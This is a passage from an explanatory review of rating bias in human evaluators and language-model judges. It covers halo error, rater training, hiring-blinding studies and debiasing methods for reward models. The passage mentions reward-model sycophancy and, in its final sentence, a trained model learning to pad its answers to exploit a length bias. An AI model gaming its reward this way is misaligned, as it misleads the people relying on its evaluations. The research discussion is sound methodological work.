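Cooper reviewed four studies in 1981, including two by Borman, and found that raters with more halo tended to be slightly more accurate, the opposite of what psychologists had expected. Halo and accuracy shared a median of 8% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.28. Raters who correctly recognise that good managers tend to be good at several things will have both high halo scores and high accuracy, so the correlation doesn't mean that halo makes people accurate.

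### Can error measures stand in for accuracy?

Error measures are convenient because they need no reference scores, but different measures of the same error can give opposite results. Saal and colleagues describe a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates using two types of scale. A graphic scale asks for a point on a line, while a mixed standard scale asks whether the person is better than, equal to or worse than various descriptions. The table shows which scale came out better:

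| Error | Measure | Better scale |
|---|---|---|
| Halo | Correlations between dimensions | Graphic |
| Halo | Principal-component analysis | No difference |
| Halo | Spread across dimensions | Mixed standard |
| Halo | Interaction between rater and worker | Mixed standard |
| Leniency | Average rating | Mixed standard |
| Leniency | Differences between raters' averages | Mixed standard |
| Leniency | Skewness | Graphic |

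A researcher who measured halo by correlations would therefore recommend the graphic scale, while one who measured it by spread would recommend the other scale. The measures disagree partly because they describe different things. For example, if half the raters are very generous and half very harsh, the overall average can equal the midpoint. The first measure of leniency would then show no problem, but the second would.

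By 1989 there were enough studies with reference scores to check whether error measures predict accuracy. Murphy and Balzer's *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) combined ten of them, with 1,096 raters, and correlated measures of halo, leniency and range restriction with Cronbach's four components of accuracy. The average correlation was 0.05, and even the 90th percentile averaged only 0.11 after statistical corrections. Murphy and Balzer found no conditions under which the relationship was stronger and advised against using error measures as indirect evidence of accuracy.

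Pulakos's data suggest that the lack of a reference standard is part of the problem. The spread of a student's ratings across dimensions had almost no relationship with accuracy. Excess correlation between dimensions, which is measured against the experts' reference scores, was weakly related to accuracy. Students with more excess correlation tended to give ratings further from those scores (r = 0.24).

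### Teaching a shared standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as an alternative to teaching people about errors. Its purpose is to give all raters the same standard for good and bad work. Pulakos's accuracy training was an early version, and Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, describes the method in more detail:

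1. The trainer explains that a job has several dimensions and that raters should watch for behaviour relevant to each.
2. Raters receive the scale and discuss the definition of each dimension.
3. The trainer gives examples of behaviour and explains which would deserve, say, a 7, a 5 or a 2.
4. Raters score practice tapes and discuss their ratings.
5. The trainer tells them the correct scores.

In the 1983 experiment, this kind of training reduced the average distance from the reference scores from 1.33 to 0.92 and brought leniency almost to zero, although the trainer had not taught the students to avoid it. The spread across dimensions became slightly smaller, so the students were more accurate but showed more halo by a standard measure. Training improved accuracy on only three of the five dimensions, which Pulakos suggests is because the scale described good and bad behaviour more precisely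 on those three. For example, the top rating for developing an employee mentioned setting up a specific program, while the top rating for rapport mentioned sincerity and warmth.

The training also has to fit the rating task. In the 1984 experiment, 144 students either judged how well managers performed or counted how often the managers showed certain behaviours. Training on standards gave the most accurate judgments of performance, but only training in recognising and counting the relevant behaviours made the counts more accurate.

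Stamoulis found that frame-of-reference training improved three of Cronbach's components of accuracy: differential elevation (distinguishing between workers), stereotype accuracy (distinguishing between dimensions) and differential accuracy (distinguishing between one person's strengths and weaknesses). The accuracy results did not support Stamoulis's expectation that the training would mainly help people whose standards were unusual to begin with.

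Two meta-analyses combined the results of many rater-training studies. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) compared error training, frame-of-reference training, teaching the rating dimensions and teaching observation. It examined their effects on halo, leniency, the accuracy of ratings and the accuracy of observations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The gains varied with the measure and appeared largest for Borman's correlation measure and for accuracy about what the workers had done. The correlation measure ignores the distance between ratings and true scores, so a large gain on it shows that raters have become better at comparing workers, but their scores could still be too high or too low.

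Some of frame-of-reference training's advantage over error training may come from how researchers set up the comparison. Stamoulis notes that in three studies, frame-of-reference trainees practised and received feedback while the other groups did not. In two of those studies, frame-of-reference training also lasted longer, for example 30 minutes compared with 15. Pulakos kept time and practice equal, but only the accuracy trainees learned the correct scores for the practice tapes. *Rater training: Understanding effects of training content, practice ratings, and feedback* tested the parts of the training separately against a stricter control group. Practice and feedback improved accuracy. The lesson on standards made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate.

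Frame-of-reference training doesn't always work, either. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to this training or none, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect, possibly because surgeons already share a standard for basic skills.

The method also depends on the experts' judgment, because raters learn the experts' view of good work and researchers then score them against it. If the experts shared a bias, the training would pass it on, and the raters would appear more accurate because they had learned it. A developer who teaches a language-model judge with graded sample answers faces the same risk.

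## What do people do when a cue is hidden or they try to correct for it?

The trainees who deliberately spread out their ratings were acting on a belief about how they were biased. According to the flexible correction model, a theory of such corrections that psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed in the 1990s, people adjust a judgment by the amount of bias they think they have, which may differ from the actual amount.

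Organisations can also hide a cue, for instance by removing names from job applications. Evaluators then can't use the cue directly, but they may try to guess it from what is left.

### Correcting by a theory of one's own bias

Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, give four conditions for correcting a bias. People must be motivated and able to look for a bias, find a possible source of it, have a theory of its direction and size, and be motivated and able to adjust for it. Thinking hard about the task is not enough, because someone can study an answer closely without suspecting that its length affects their judgment.

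The model predicts three kinds of mistake. A judge who gives long answers an extra 0.5 points but believes the figure is 0.7 will subtract 0.7 and overcorrect, leaving a bias of −0.2. A judge who has no length bias but believes they favour long answers by 0.3 will create a bias of −0.3. A judge who favours long answers by 0.2 but believes they favour short ones will add points to long answers and increase the bias.

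Petty and colleagues tested the model on 120 students at Ohio State University. Each student read an interview with a speaker, then the speaker's argument for compulsory final-year exams. The likable speaker praised Ohio State over the rival University of Michigan, and the dislikable one did the reverse. The arguments were either strong or weak. Just before giving their opinion of the exams, half the students read an instruction not to let their view of the speaker influence them. The table shows average support for the exams, in standardised units:

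| Speaker | No instruction | Instruction to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | +0.18 | −0.07 |
| Dislikable | −0.35 | +0.23 |
| Difference | +0.53 | −0.30 |

The instruction removed the likable speaker's advantage and slightly reversed it. Most of the change came from students who had read the dislikable speaker's arguments, perhaps because they were more worried about being unfair to someone they disliked. Strong arguments raised support by about the same amount with and without the instruction, so the students corrected for the speaker without changing how much they relied on the arguments.

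A second experiment tested whether people would correct a bias they didn't have. All 56 students read the strong arguments. Half heard that the exams might start the next year, which gave them reason to read carefully. The others heard that the exams were ten years away and had to remember a seven-digit number while they read. Without an instruction, the distracted students rated the exams 12.14 after the likable speaker and 6.00 after the dislikable one, on a scale from −16 to +16. The speaker hardly mattered to the careful readers, who gave ratings of 9.00 and 8.43.

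The instruction had a similar effect on both groups. Averaged over the two, support was 9.29 after the likable speaker and 11.64 after the dislikable one. The careful readers had corrected for a bias they barely had, and the dislikable speaker ended up persuading them more. The model predicts this reversal, but the experiment had only about seven students per condition, and even the evidence that careful reading had weakened the bias was borderline (p < 0.09).

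Midway through the same experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State, and the researchers analysed the later sessions separately. In those sessions, the instruction had no effect, and students reported making less effort to ignore the speaker. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a strong dislike that feels justified. This explanation fits the model's requirement that people be motivated to correct, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

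Warnings have had mixed results elsewhere too. A 1994 review, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), found that awareness of a bias removed it in some studies, while in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. *Overcorrection* describes people correcting too much when they compared two job candidates, each with two positive letters of recommendation. One candidate also had a negative letter, which turned out to be irrelevant. Evaluators should then have rated the two equally, but they preferred the candidate whose negative letter they had to disregard.

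All of these mistakes concern the target bias. The flexible correction model gives no reason to expect someone who corrects for length to start favouring formatting, unless they also have a theory about formatting.

### Telling examiners about their marking

Examiners who mark writing tests don't have to rely on their own theories about their bias, because testing organisations can estimate how severe each examiner is and tell them. But examiners still have to decide how much to adjust their marks. Someone who marks half a band too low and responds by adding 0.8 of a band becomes 0.3 of a band too generous. A report of the average size of errors would show this as an improvement, so only a signed measure for each examiner can show that they overcorrected.

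Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment*, found that examiners varied considerably in how receptive they were to an online program for marking undergraduates' English. *Re-training writing raters online* compared online with face-to-face retraining. Afterwards, the online group may have been slightly more consistent, while marks from the face-to-face group varied slightly more. Training generally improves examiners' consistency more than it corrects their severity, so harsh examiners tend to remain harsher than generous ones.

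Feedback on particular answers seems more reliable. In two experiments in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, newly trained raters received feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored. One version explained the correct score in prose, and the other listed the response's strengths and weaknesses on a form. Both made raters more accurate than no feedback, and the form worked at least as well as the prose. Feedback may work because raters who learn the correct score for an answer don't need a theory of their own bias.

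### Removing the question about criminal records

Hiding a cue means that nobody has to decide how much to correct for it. Rinne (2014), in *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, explains that anonymous applications should also suit firms that want the most productive workers, if recruiters then choose only on skills and qualifications. That condition fails if recruiters infer the hidden cue from the remaining information.

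Many American states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which remove the checkbox about criminal convictions from job application forms but let employers check records later in the hiring process. Supporters hoped the laws would also help black men, who are more likely to have a record. Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 fictitious online applications for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place's law took effect in 2015. They sent applications in pairs, one with a typically white name and one with a typically black name, and randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction.

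Records mattered a great deal to employers that asked about them. Applicants without a conviction received 62% more callbacks than applicants with one. Once employers removed the question, this effect disappeared, but the effect of race grew:

| Measure | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Callbacks to white applicants, where the employer removed the question | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| Callbacks to black applicants, where the employer removed the question | 10.5% | 11.0% |
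| White advantage at those employers | 0.7 points | 4.0 points |
| White advantage at unaffected employers | 2.7 points | 2.2 points |

Most of the unaffected employers had never asked about criminal records, so they show what would probably have happened without the law. Relative to them, the white advantage grew by 3.7 percentage points. In a sample of the same shops before and after the law, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than black applicants before it and 45% more after. The published version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), gives 43% rather than 45%.

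This is one of the clearest measured cases of bias substitution. The applications were otherwise equivalent, so the callback gap measures the weight employers gave to race itself, not to qualifications associated with it. As when the linear judge was refitted without length, the hidden cue still mattered: employers cared about criminal records and apparently used race to guess who had one. After allowing for changes at unaffected employers, callback rates fell by about two percentage points for black applicants and rose by about two for white applicants, so employers may have assumed that black applicants had records and that white applicants did not.

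Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of black Americans and 6% of others have a felony conviction, and a conviction lowered the callback rate by 5.2 points. If employers had guessed from those rates, hiding records would have widened the racial gap by roughly one point (0.19 × 5.2). The actual increase was almost four times as large. The rates for young men applying to these jobs may differ from those for the whole population, but the published article also concludes that employers were probably relying on exaggerated impressions of the racial difference in conviction rates. However, the increase is measured imprecisely, since its p-value of about 0.04 implies a 95% interval from just above zero to nearly eight points. That interval includes the one-point increase expected from accurate guessing.

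The shift did not clearly spread to other cues. Agan and Starr also varied whether applicants had spent a year out of work and whether they had a GED, an alternative to a high-school diploma. The penalty for the year out of work appeared to grow by about 2.5 points, but this could be chance. The change for the GED was smaller.

### Did employment change?

Studies that use fictitious applicants can measure callbacks but not hiring. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box,"* therefore used a large government survey to compare places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times between 2004 and 2014. After a law took effect, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. It fell by 2.3 points among similar Hispanic men, though the evidence for that drop is weaker. Older black men without degrees, who are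 less likely to have been in prison recently, became more likely to have a job. This suggests that employers were guessing who had a criminal record, and not simply acting on a dislike of black applicants.

Later work makes the employment result much less certain. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected errors in the coding of the laws. The estimate barely changed in the survey that Doleac and Hansen had used, but a second, much larger survey with more power to detect an effect no longer showed one. In *Ban-the-Box Laws* (2024), Kaestner and Wang extended the analysis of the first survey to 2019. They found a fall of three to four points in young black men's employment up to 2014, a rise of two points after that, and no statistically significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs. Such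 laws affect too few jobs to explain so large a change, so Kaestner and Wang suspect the result is spurious.

The laws may not help people with records much either. Rose found that a 2013 Seattle law had negligible effects on their employment and earnings, possibly because employers ran background checks later. If so, the bias moved to a later stage of hiring, where a study of callbacks would miss it.

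Evidence from the opposite policy, giving employers more information, supports the idea that employers guess when information is hidden. Doleac and Hansen cite Wozniak (2015), who found that black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests. A negative test apparently helped applicants whom employers would otherwise have suspected of drug use because of their race. The callback experiment also supports the idea of guessing, but it remains unclear whether hiding criminal records lowered black employment.

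### Anonymous résumés in France

Hiding a cue can also do harm when evaluators had been using it to help the disadvantaged group. In 2009, the French public employment service invited firms with more than 50 employees to try anonymous résumés, and 62% agreed. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, randomly assigned the participating firms' vacancies to receive ordinary résumés or ones without the applicant's name, address, age, nationality, photograph and family details. They counted immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods as minority candidates.

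The results were the opposite of what the government had wanted. According to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials, other candidates had an advantage of 2.4 percentage points in getting an interview with ordinary résumés and 13 points with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. The total number of interviews didn't change, so the firms were choosing different people.

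One of the two reasons Behaghel and colleagues give is that, with ordinary résumés, the firms that volunteered interviewed and hired minority candidates more often than the firms that declined. Anonymity kept the volunteers from favouring these candidates, much as removing one of two cancelling biases exposes the other.

The other reason is that the firms lost context. Minority candidates more often had gaps in their work history, and firms had been more willing to overlook these when they knew the candidate's background. For example, a firm might deduct four points for a year without work, but only one if the candidate lives where jobs are scarce. Without addresses, it might deduct three from everyone. Candidates from areas with few jobs then lose two more points than before, and the others lose one fewer. The linear judge can't reproduce this, because its weight for one cue never depends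 on another. A language-model judge could have the same problem if an evaluator strips the markdown from a table and the judge penalises the resulting jumble of numbers as unclear.

We can't predict from the trial what a compulsory scheme would do. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* notes that firms in general may behave quite differently from those that volunteered. The French government still abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results.

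### Blind review without a loss of quality

Blinding worked much better at an academic conference. Earlier researchers, such as Goldin and Rouse in their 2000 study of orchestra auditions behind a screen, mostly studied who benefits from blinding, not whether evaluators still pick the best candidates. Haruka Uchida measured both, as described in CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025). Uchida randomly assigned 245 reviewers at a computational neuroscience conference to see authors' names or not, then assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers of each kind. Both kinds scored the same papers, so differences between their scores could be due to the names but not to the papers.

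Reviewers who saw names scored senior researchers higher than students, and applicants from the top 20 institutions higher than others. Both gaps shrank when reviewers couldn't see names. The difference in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers almost disappeared, but blinding had no significant effect on the gap between men and women.

To check whether blinding had removed useful information, Uchida followed the papers for five years. The blind scores predicted citations and publication as well as the scores from reviewers who saw names did. This is a fairly demanding test of blinding, because famous authors may attract citations through their fame, which would favour those reviewers' scores. But blind reviewers could still have relied more on other cues, such as polished writing, without their scores becoming any worse at predicting citations.

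The conference may have avoided the problems of the other two policies because its reviewers had a good substitute for the hidden cue. They could read a two-page summary of the research, while an employer reading an entry-level application has little direct evidence of how the applicant will behave at work.

### Telling the explanations apart

When hiding or correcting for one cue makes another bias look worse, there are at least three possible explanations:

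| Explanation | What the evaluator does | What researchers should see |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Guesses the hidden cue from a remaining one | The remaining cue gains weight, most of all among evaluators who think the two are closely linked |
| Lost context | Misreads other information that the hidden cue had explained | A penalty grows for the people whose circumstances had excused it |
| Overcorrection | Knows or suspects the cue and adjusts too far | The target bias reverses, even if the evaluator can see the cue |

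Comparing the average gaps before and after can't separate these. Agan and Starr wrote the applications, so they could vary race independently of everything else, but they didn't ask employers what they believed about applicants' records. They also note that separating harm to black applicants without records from help to white applicants with records would take an enormous sample.

Uchida did collect reviewers' beliefs in a second experiment at the same conference. Reviewers predicted each paper's citations and publication, and judged other matters such as how much accepting the applicant would benefit others. Uchida then used the blind scores to measure each paper's content, and asked how much of the remaining gap in the non-blind scores came from accurate beliefs about quality, mistaken beliefs, goals other than quality, or anything else. Reviewers were too pessimistic about students'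 papers and expected students to give worse talks, which together explained the whole gap between students and senior researchers. Neither explained the gap between institutions, which looked more like a plain preference for prestigious ones.

A full test would combine the two designs and add an instruction to ignore the cue. Researchers would give the same applications to three randomly assigned groups of evaluators: one that sees the cue, one that doesn't, and one that sees it but is asked to ignore it. They would vary the remaining cues independently and ask the evaluators who can't see the cue to guess it. If those guesses predict how much weight a remaining cue gains, inference is the likely cause. If evaluators penalize some applicants more for a year out of work only when the applicants' background is hidden, and the guesses don't account for this, the cause is more likely lost context.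 Overcorrection would appear in the third group as a reversal of the first group's preference.

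## Should judge biases be handled one at a time or together?

The hiring policies each dealt with a single cue, and most corrections for judges also target one bias at a time. The alternative is to estimate or remove several at once. The choice depends mainly on whether the biases are independent and whether the developer can measure all of them.

### The case for separate corrections

Each separate correction takes little effort, and its effects are easy to trace. If a developer changes one thing and then measures every bias again, any difference comes from that change or from chance. If the developer makes five changes at once and the formatting bias gets worse, they have to test the changes separately to find out which one caused it.

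Averaging over both orders doesn't require an estimate of the bias. Let d be the log-odds that a judge picks answer A when position has no effect, and let b be the bonus for coming first. The log-odds are d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second, so their average is d for any b. Averaging probabilities works almost as well. With d = 0.4 and b = 1, the probabilities are 80% and 35%, which average 58%, while a judge with no position bias would give 60%. For equally good answers, the average is exactly 50%.

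If position and length don't interact, a bonus for length is the same in both orders, so averaging over the two orders doesn't change it. If they do interact, averaging can leave a length bias. For example, if coming first adds 1.0 to the log-odds of a long answer but only 0.6 to those of a short one, then between equally good answers the long one has log-odds of +1.0 in first place and −0.6 in second, an average of +0.2 in its favour. Random ordering would give the same average, so swapping the order neither creates this bias nor removes it.

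It is reasonable to assume that position bias is independent of the other biases, because an evaluator can put any answer in either place. The same assumption is poor for length, markdown and tone, because they are part of the answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed published results and found that such cues are correlated with one another in deployed reward models and also carry some information about quality.

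### Several cues in one regression

When cues are correlated, estimating them together separates their effects. In the linear judge with a correlation of 0.6, a line fitted to length alone has a slope of 0.68, and one fitted to formatting alone has a slope of 0.60. Each slope contains 0.6 times the other cue's weight. With a for the weight of length and b for the weight of formatting:

a + 0.6b = 0.68

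0.6a + b = 0.60

The solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the true weights. A regression that includes both cues solves these equations. Chatbot Arena's style control uses this method to handle length and three markdown features.

Estimating the weights of two cues together is less precise when the cues are correlated. If their correlation is r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. That is about 1.6 times at a correlation of 0.6 and 5.3 times at 0.9, so at 0.9 an evaluator needs over five times as many answers for the same precision.

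### Training a reward model against several biases

Developers can also build the correction into a reward model's training. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained causal reward models, which should give an answer the same score if only an irrelevant feature, such as its length, changed. Researchers rarely have both versions of an answer, so the team used a weaker condition and required scores to have the same distribution at every length. They grouped answers by length and penalized differences between the groups' score distributions.

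This condition can remove deserved differences in score. If longer answers are better on average, they should score higher on average, but the penalty discourages that. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* similarly objects that the penalty can collapse the scores of groups of answers that really differ. Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional version, which compares answers only within the preferred group or within the rejected group.

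The researchers used separate datasets to test length bias, sycophancy, reliance on particular concepts and discrimination, so the results don't show whether correcting for length affected sycophancy. But in two of the tests, they measured several related biases together. In one, models classified reviews of restaurants, films and shoes as positive or negative, and the researchers measured how much mentioning a concept, such as food or price, affected the classification. Both versions of the correction reduced the bias for all nine concepts, but on film reviews that mentioned the concept, the conditional version lowered average accuracy from 73.9% to 57.6%.

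The other test was on discrimination, and the penalty covered gender, race and age together. The table shows how strongly each affected decisions by the trained models on questions that suggest a person's background without stating it directly. Zero means no effect:

| Reward model | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
| Conditional causal | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 |
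| Unconditional causal | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 |

With the conditional version, race and age bias fell while gender bias rose by almost half. Joint training evidently doesn't rule out bias substitution, even among the biases it targets. The average of the three still fell, from 0.224 to 0.168, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the increase. But the coefficients have no margins of error, so the increase could be due to chance.

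Information-theoretic debiasing replaces the comparison of distributions with a classifier. While the reward model trains, a small second network uses its internal representation to predict which of two answers is longer. The training objective rewards the reward model for making this prediction difficult, and this approach also covers nonlinear relationships. To correct for sycophancy as well as length, the researchers added a second classifier.

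In that experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 40% or 80% of the training pairs. In 70% of those pairs it went on the preferred answer, so the reward model could learn to favour the phrase. They then measured how strongly reward correlated with length, and how often the reward model picked the better answer when the worse one contained the phrase:

| Pairs with the phrase | Correction | Correlation with length | Accuracy |
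|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 0.481 | 82.6% |
| 40% | Length only | 0.424 | – |
| 40% | Sycophancy only | – | 88.6% |
| 40% | Both | 0.445 | 84.4% |
| 80% | None | 0.467 | 79.7% |
| 80% | Length only | 0.408 | – |
| 80% | Sycophancy only | – | 86.2% |
| 80% | Both | 0.424 | 85.1% |

The joint correction improved both measures, but each by less than the correction aimed at that bias alone. It did best on RM-Bench, with an overall accuracy of 70.0% in the 40% condition, compared with 68.4% for the length correction and 67.3% for no correction. The researchers did not report sycophancy for the length-only model or length bias for the sycophancy-only model, so those cells are empty and it is unknown whether either single correction made the other bias worse.

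A fixed phrase is also much easier to detect than real sycophancy. When *One Bias After Another* removed a sycophancy direction from the AllenAI reward model, the model's acceptance of users' wrong suggestions fell from 50.0% to 36.2% on MMLU but rose on school mathematics.

Another way to train against several biases is to pool edited examples for all of them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for length, jargon and vagueness. After training, reward models favoured the longer answer in 45.2% of comparisons, down from 60.1%. Their preference for the answer with more jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, and for the vaguer answer from about 61% to 38.5%. Scores on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%. People favoured the longer answer 33.7% of the time and the one with more jargon 20.9% of the time, so the reward models moved towards human preferences on both without overshooting. None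 of the three biases grew, which makes this the clearest success for joint treatment here.

### Can a method remove biases that nobody has listed?

All of these methods need a label for each bias. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, studied when a developer could work without such labels. They assume that hidden variables generate each answer and that only some of them depend on an irrelevant feature. If the developer can measure the feature, a network learns to compress each answer into two blocks of numbers and reconstruct the answer from them. A penalty keeps one block independent of the feature, and the reward model takes only that block as input. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this block keeps all the information in the variables that are independent of the feature.

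The guarantee has a drawback when the feature is length. Any aspect of quality that varies with length ends up in the discarded block, so the reward model would lose it.

If nobody has measured the irrelevant features, the theory relies on differences between raters. One rater may be swayed by length and another by tone, but both care about correctness, so the method keeps only what influences every rater. The proof requires that no irrelevant feature influences all of them. If every rater favours long answers, the method treats length as part of quality.

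Ng and colleagues tested only the version with labels, on sycophancy and concept bias separately. As the link between the irrelevant feature and the right answer weakened, the method's worst accuracy was 63% for sycophancy and 60% for concept bias, compared with 54% and 34% for a causal reward model and 47% and 31% for an ordinary one. Random scoring was 49% accurate on both. The tests used BERT and GPT-2, two small, old models. They also don't show what happens to one bias when the method removes the other.

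### Does the order of corrections matter?

If the weights are exact, a developer can correct two biases in either order, or both at once, and get the same result. Subtracting one cue's term from a fixed reward doesn't change the other cues' weights on the same answers, so the weight used in the second correction is the same as it was before the first.

This fails if the developer estimates each bias alone. After subtracting the raw slope for length, 0.68L, the judge is Q − 0.18L + 0.3F. The raw slope for formatting is now 0.3 − 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.19 instead of 0.60, because the first correction changed it. The final result therefore depends on the order:

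| Corrections | Weight of length | Weight of formatting | Bias variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Exact weights, in any order | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw slope for length, then for formatting | −0.18 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Raw slope for formatting, then for length | 0.18 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Both original raw slopes at once | −0.18 | −0.30 | 0.19 |

Subtracting both original slopes at once is the worst of these corrections, because it removes the overlap between length and formatting twice. Correcting the biases together helps only if the developer also estimates them together. Sequential correction can also reach the right answer if the developer repeats the corrections. Each further correction leaves a weight 0.6 times the size of the one before, so both weights approach zero.

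Directions in a reward model's internal representation can also interfere with each other. Suppose the length and formatting directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and an answer's projection onto each is 1. Removing the length direction and then the original formatting direction leaves a projection of −0.24 onto the length direction, so part of the length signal has returned with the opposite sign. The developer can avoid this by removing the plane containing both directions, or by recalculating the formatting direction from vectors that no longer contain length.

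The order of corrections can matter again when biases are re-estimated on new answers. If the reward isn't linear, a cue's estimated weight depends on the answers used to estimate it. A developer who corrects for length, trains a model and then estimates formatting bias on that model's answers may therefore end up with a different reward from one who starts with formatting.

The order of corrections can also matter when a developer combines different methods. Suppose a judge compares two equally good answers, adding 0.5 points to the longer one for its length and 0.4 points to whichever comes first. The longer answer leads by 0.9 when it comes first and by 0.1 when it comes second, so it wins both times and the order-swapping rule records a win. If the developer subtracts the length points first, the longer answer leads by 0.4 when it comes first and trails by 0.4 when it comes second, and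 the rule correctly records a tie. Corrections that need scores should therefore come before any rule that reduces scores to verdicts.

### Estimating raters, tasks and ability together

Testing organisations have long used joint estimation to deal with severe and lenient examiners. An examiner's average mark is a poor measure of severity, because a fair examiner who happens to receive weak essays also gives low marks. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s, estimates writers, tasks and examiners at the same time:

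log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the writer receives a mark of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of one mark lower. B is the writer's ability, D is the difficulty of the task, C is the examiner's severity, and Fₖ is the difficulty of getting from mark k − 1 to mark k. B, D, C and Fₖ are all on the same log-odds scale.

For example, suppose a writer with an ability of 1.0 attempts a task of difficulty 0.3, and the step from a 5 to a 6 has a difficulty of 0.4. If the examiner's severity is 0.5, the log-odds of a 6 rather than a 5 are 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the writer has a 45% chance of the 6 if the mark is one of those two. With a lenient examiner whose severity is −0.5, the chance is 69%. After estimating severity, the analyst can report what the writer would have received from an average examiner.

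To compare examiners, the analyst needs some overlap in the writers they mark. If one group of examiners marks only one group of writers, the analyst can't tell severe examiners from weak writers. The basic model also gives each examiner a single severity, so it can't show that an examiner is harsh only on short essays unless the analyst adds a term for that. And because it measures severity relative to the other examiners, it can't detect an error they all share, such as every examiner being half a mark too generous.

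The same model could correct language-model judges that grade single answers. It is less useful in pairwise comparison, because a judge's severity applies equally to both answers and cancels out.

### What agreement between judges can't correct

A panel's errors cancel only if the judges make different ones. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to remove errors that judges share. They treat each judge's score as a mixture of quality, hidden factors that affect several judges, and noise. Their method uses the relationships between the judges' scores to separate direct links between particular judges from a few factors that influence many of them. It treats the strongest shared factor as quality and gives more weight to the judges that reflect it best.

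On all six datasets of scores, with panels of 11 to 20 small models, this method gave the lowest error. Its largest improvement over a majority vote was 26.8%, but on that dataset it improved on a plain average by only about 9%. On six datasets of preferences and classifications, one of the method's two versions came first in five cases. The choice of version mattered a great deal. On one preference dataset, the weaker version was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a plain average.

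Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on a 2024 dataset in which GPT-4 had added emojis or formatting to some answers and fake citations to others. With a plain average, the emojis or formatting moved the panel's scores by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale, and the fake citations moved them by 0.33. The new method cut these shifts by about a quarter, to 0.38 and 0.23, without anyone having to identify the biases in advance. The test didn't combine the two cues in one answer.

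The method's weak point is its assumption that quality is the strongest shared factor. If the answers are about equally good but differ greatly in length, a shared preference for length could be stronger, and the method would then reward the most biased judges. To guard against this, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the quality factor.

Another approach is to adjust each judge towards the panel's consensus. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win earns more points against a stronger opponent. A small network compares the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer to the same question. Its output determines how much the verdict counts and whether it is softened. Training moves the ratings from ten judges towards their average, without human labels.

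On 100 new prompts, the adjustment reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' ratings already had a correlation of 0.89. A developer who can run all ten judges would therefore do better to average their ratings, while the adjustment could help one who has to rely on a single judge.

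Agreement can increase while accuracy falls. In a version of the experiment without the comparison to the judge's own answer, the spread fell even further, by 66.2%, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, lower than before any correction.

Consensus adjustment doesn't remove biases that judges share. Suppose three judges give long answers an undeserved 0, 0.4 and 0.8 points. Moving all three to their average makes them agree perfectly, but each now gives 0.4 undeserved points. The total bias is still 1.2 points, and the one fair judge has become biased. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection and note that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share. The theory of Ng and colleagues and the Rasch model have the same limit. Distinguishing a shared bias from quality requires information beyond the judges' agreement.

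### Aiming at accuracy instead

A developer can bring in that information by measuring how close the judge comes to a trusted standard, rather than how free it is of listed biases. Frame-of-reference training does this for human raters. For a language-model judge, the developer could collect expert scores and fit a regression that predicts them from the judge's score and the measured cues. With the linear judge, the best fit is S − 0.5L − 0.3F, which equals Q exactly, even if longer answers are better on average.

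Real judges' scores are noisy, so if longer answers tend to be better, length helps predict the expert's score. The best fit may therefore keep some credit for length. This makes the scores more accurate on average, but it is unfair to a good short answer, and a model trained on the scores would learn to add padding.

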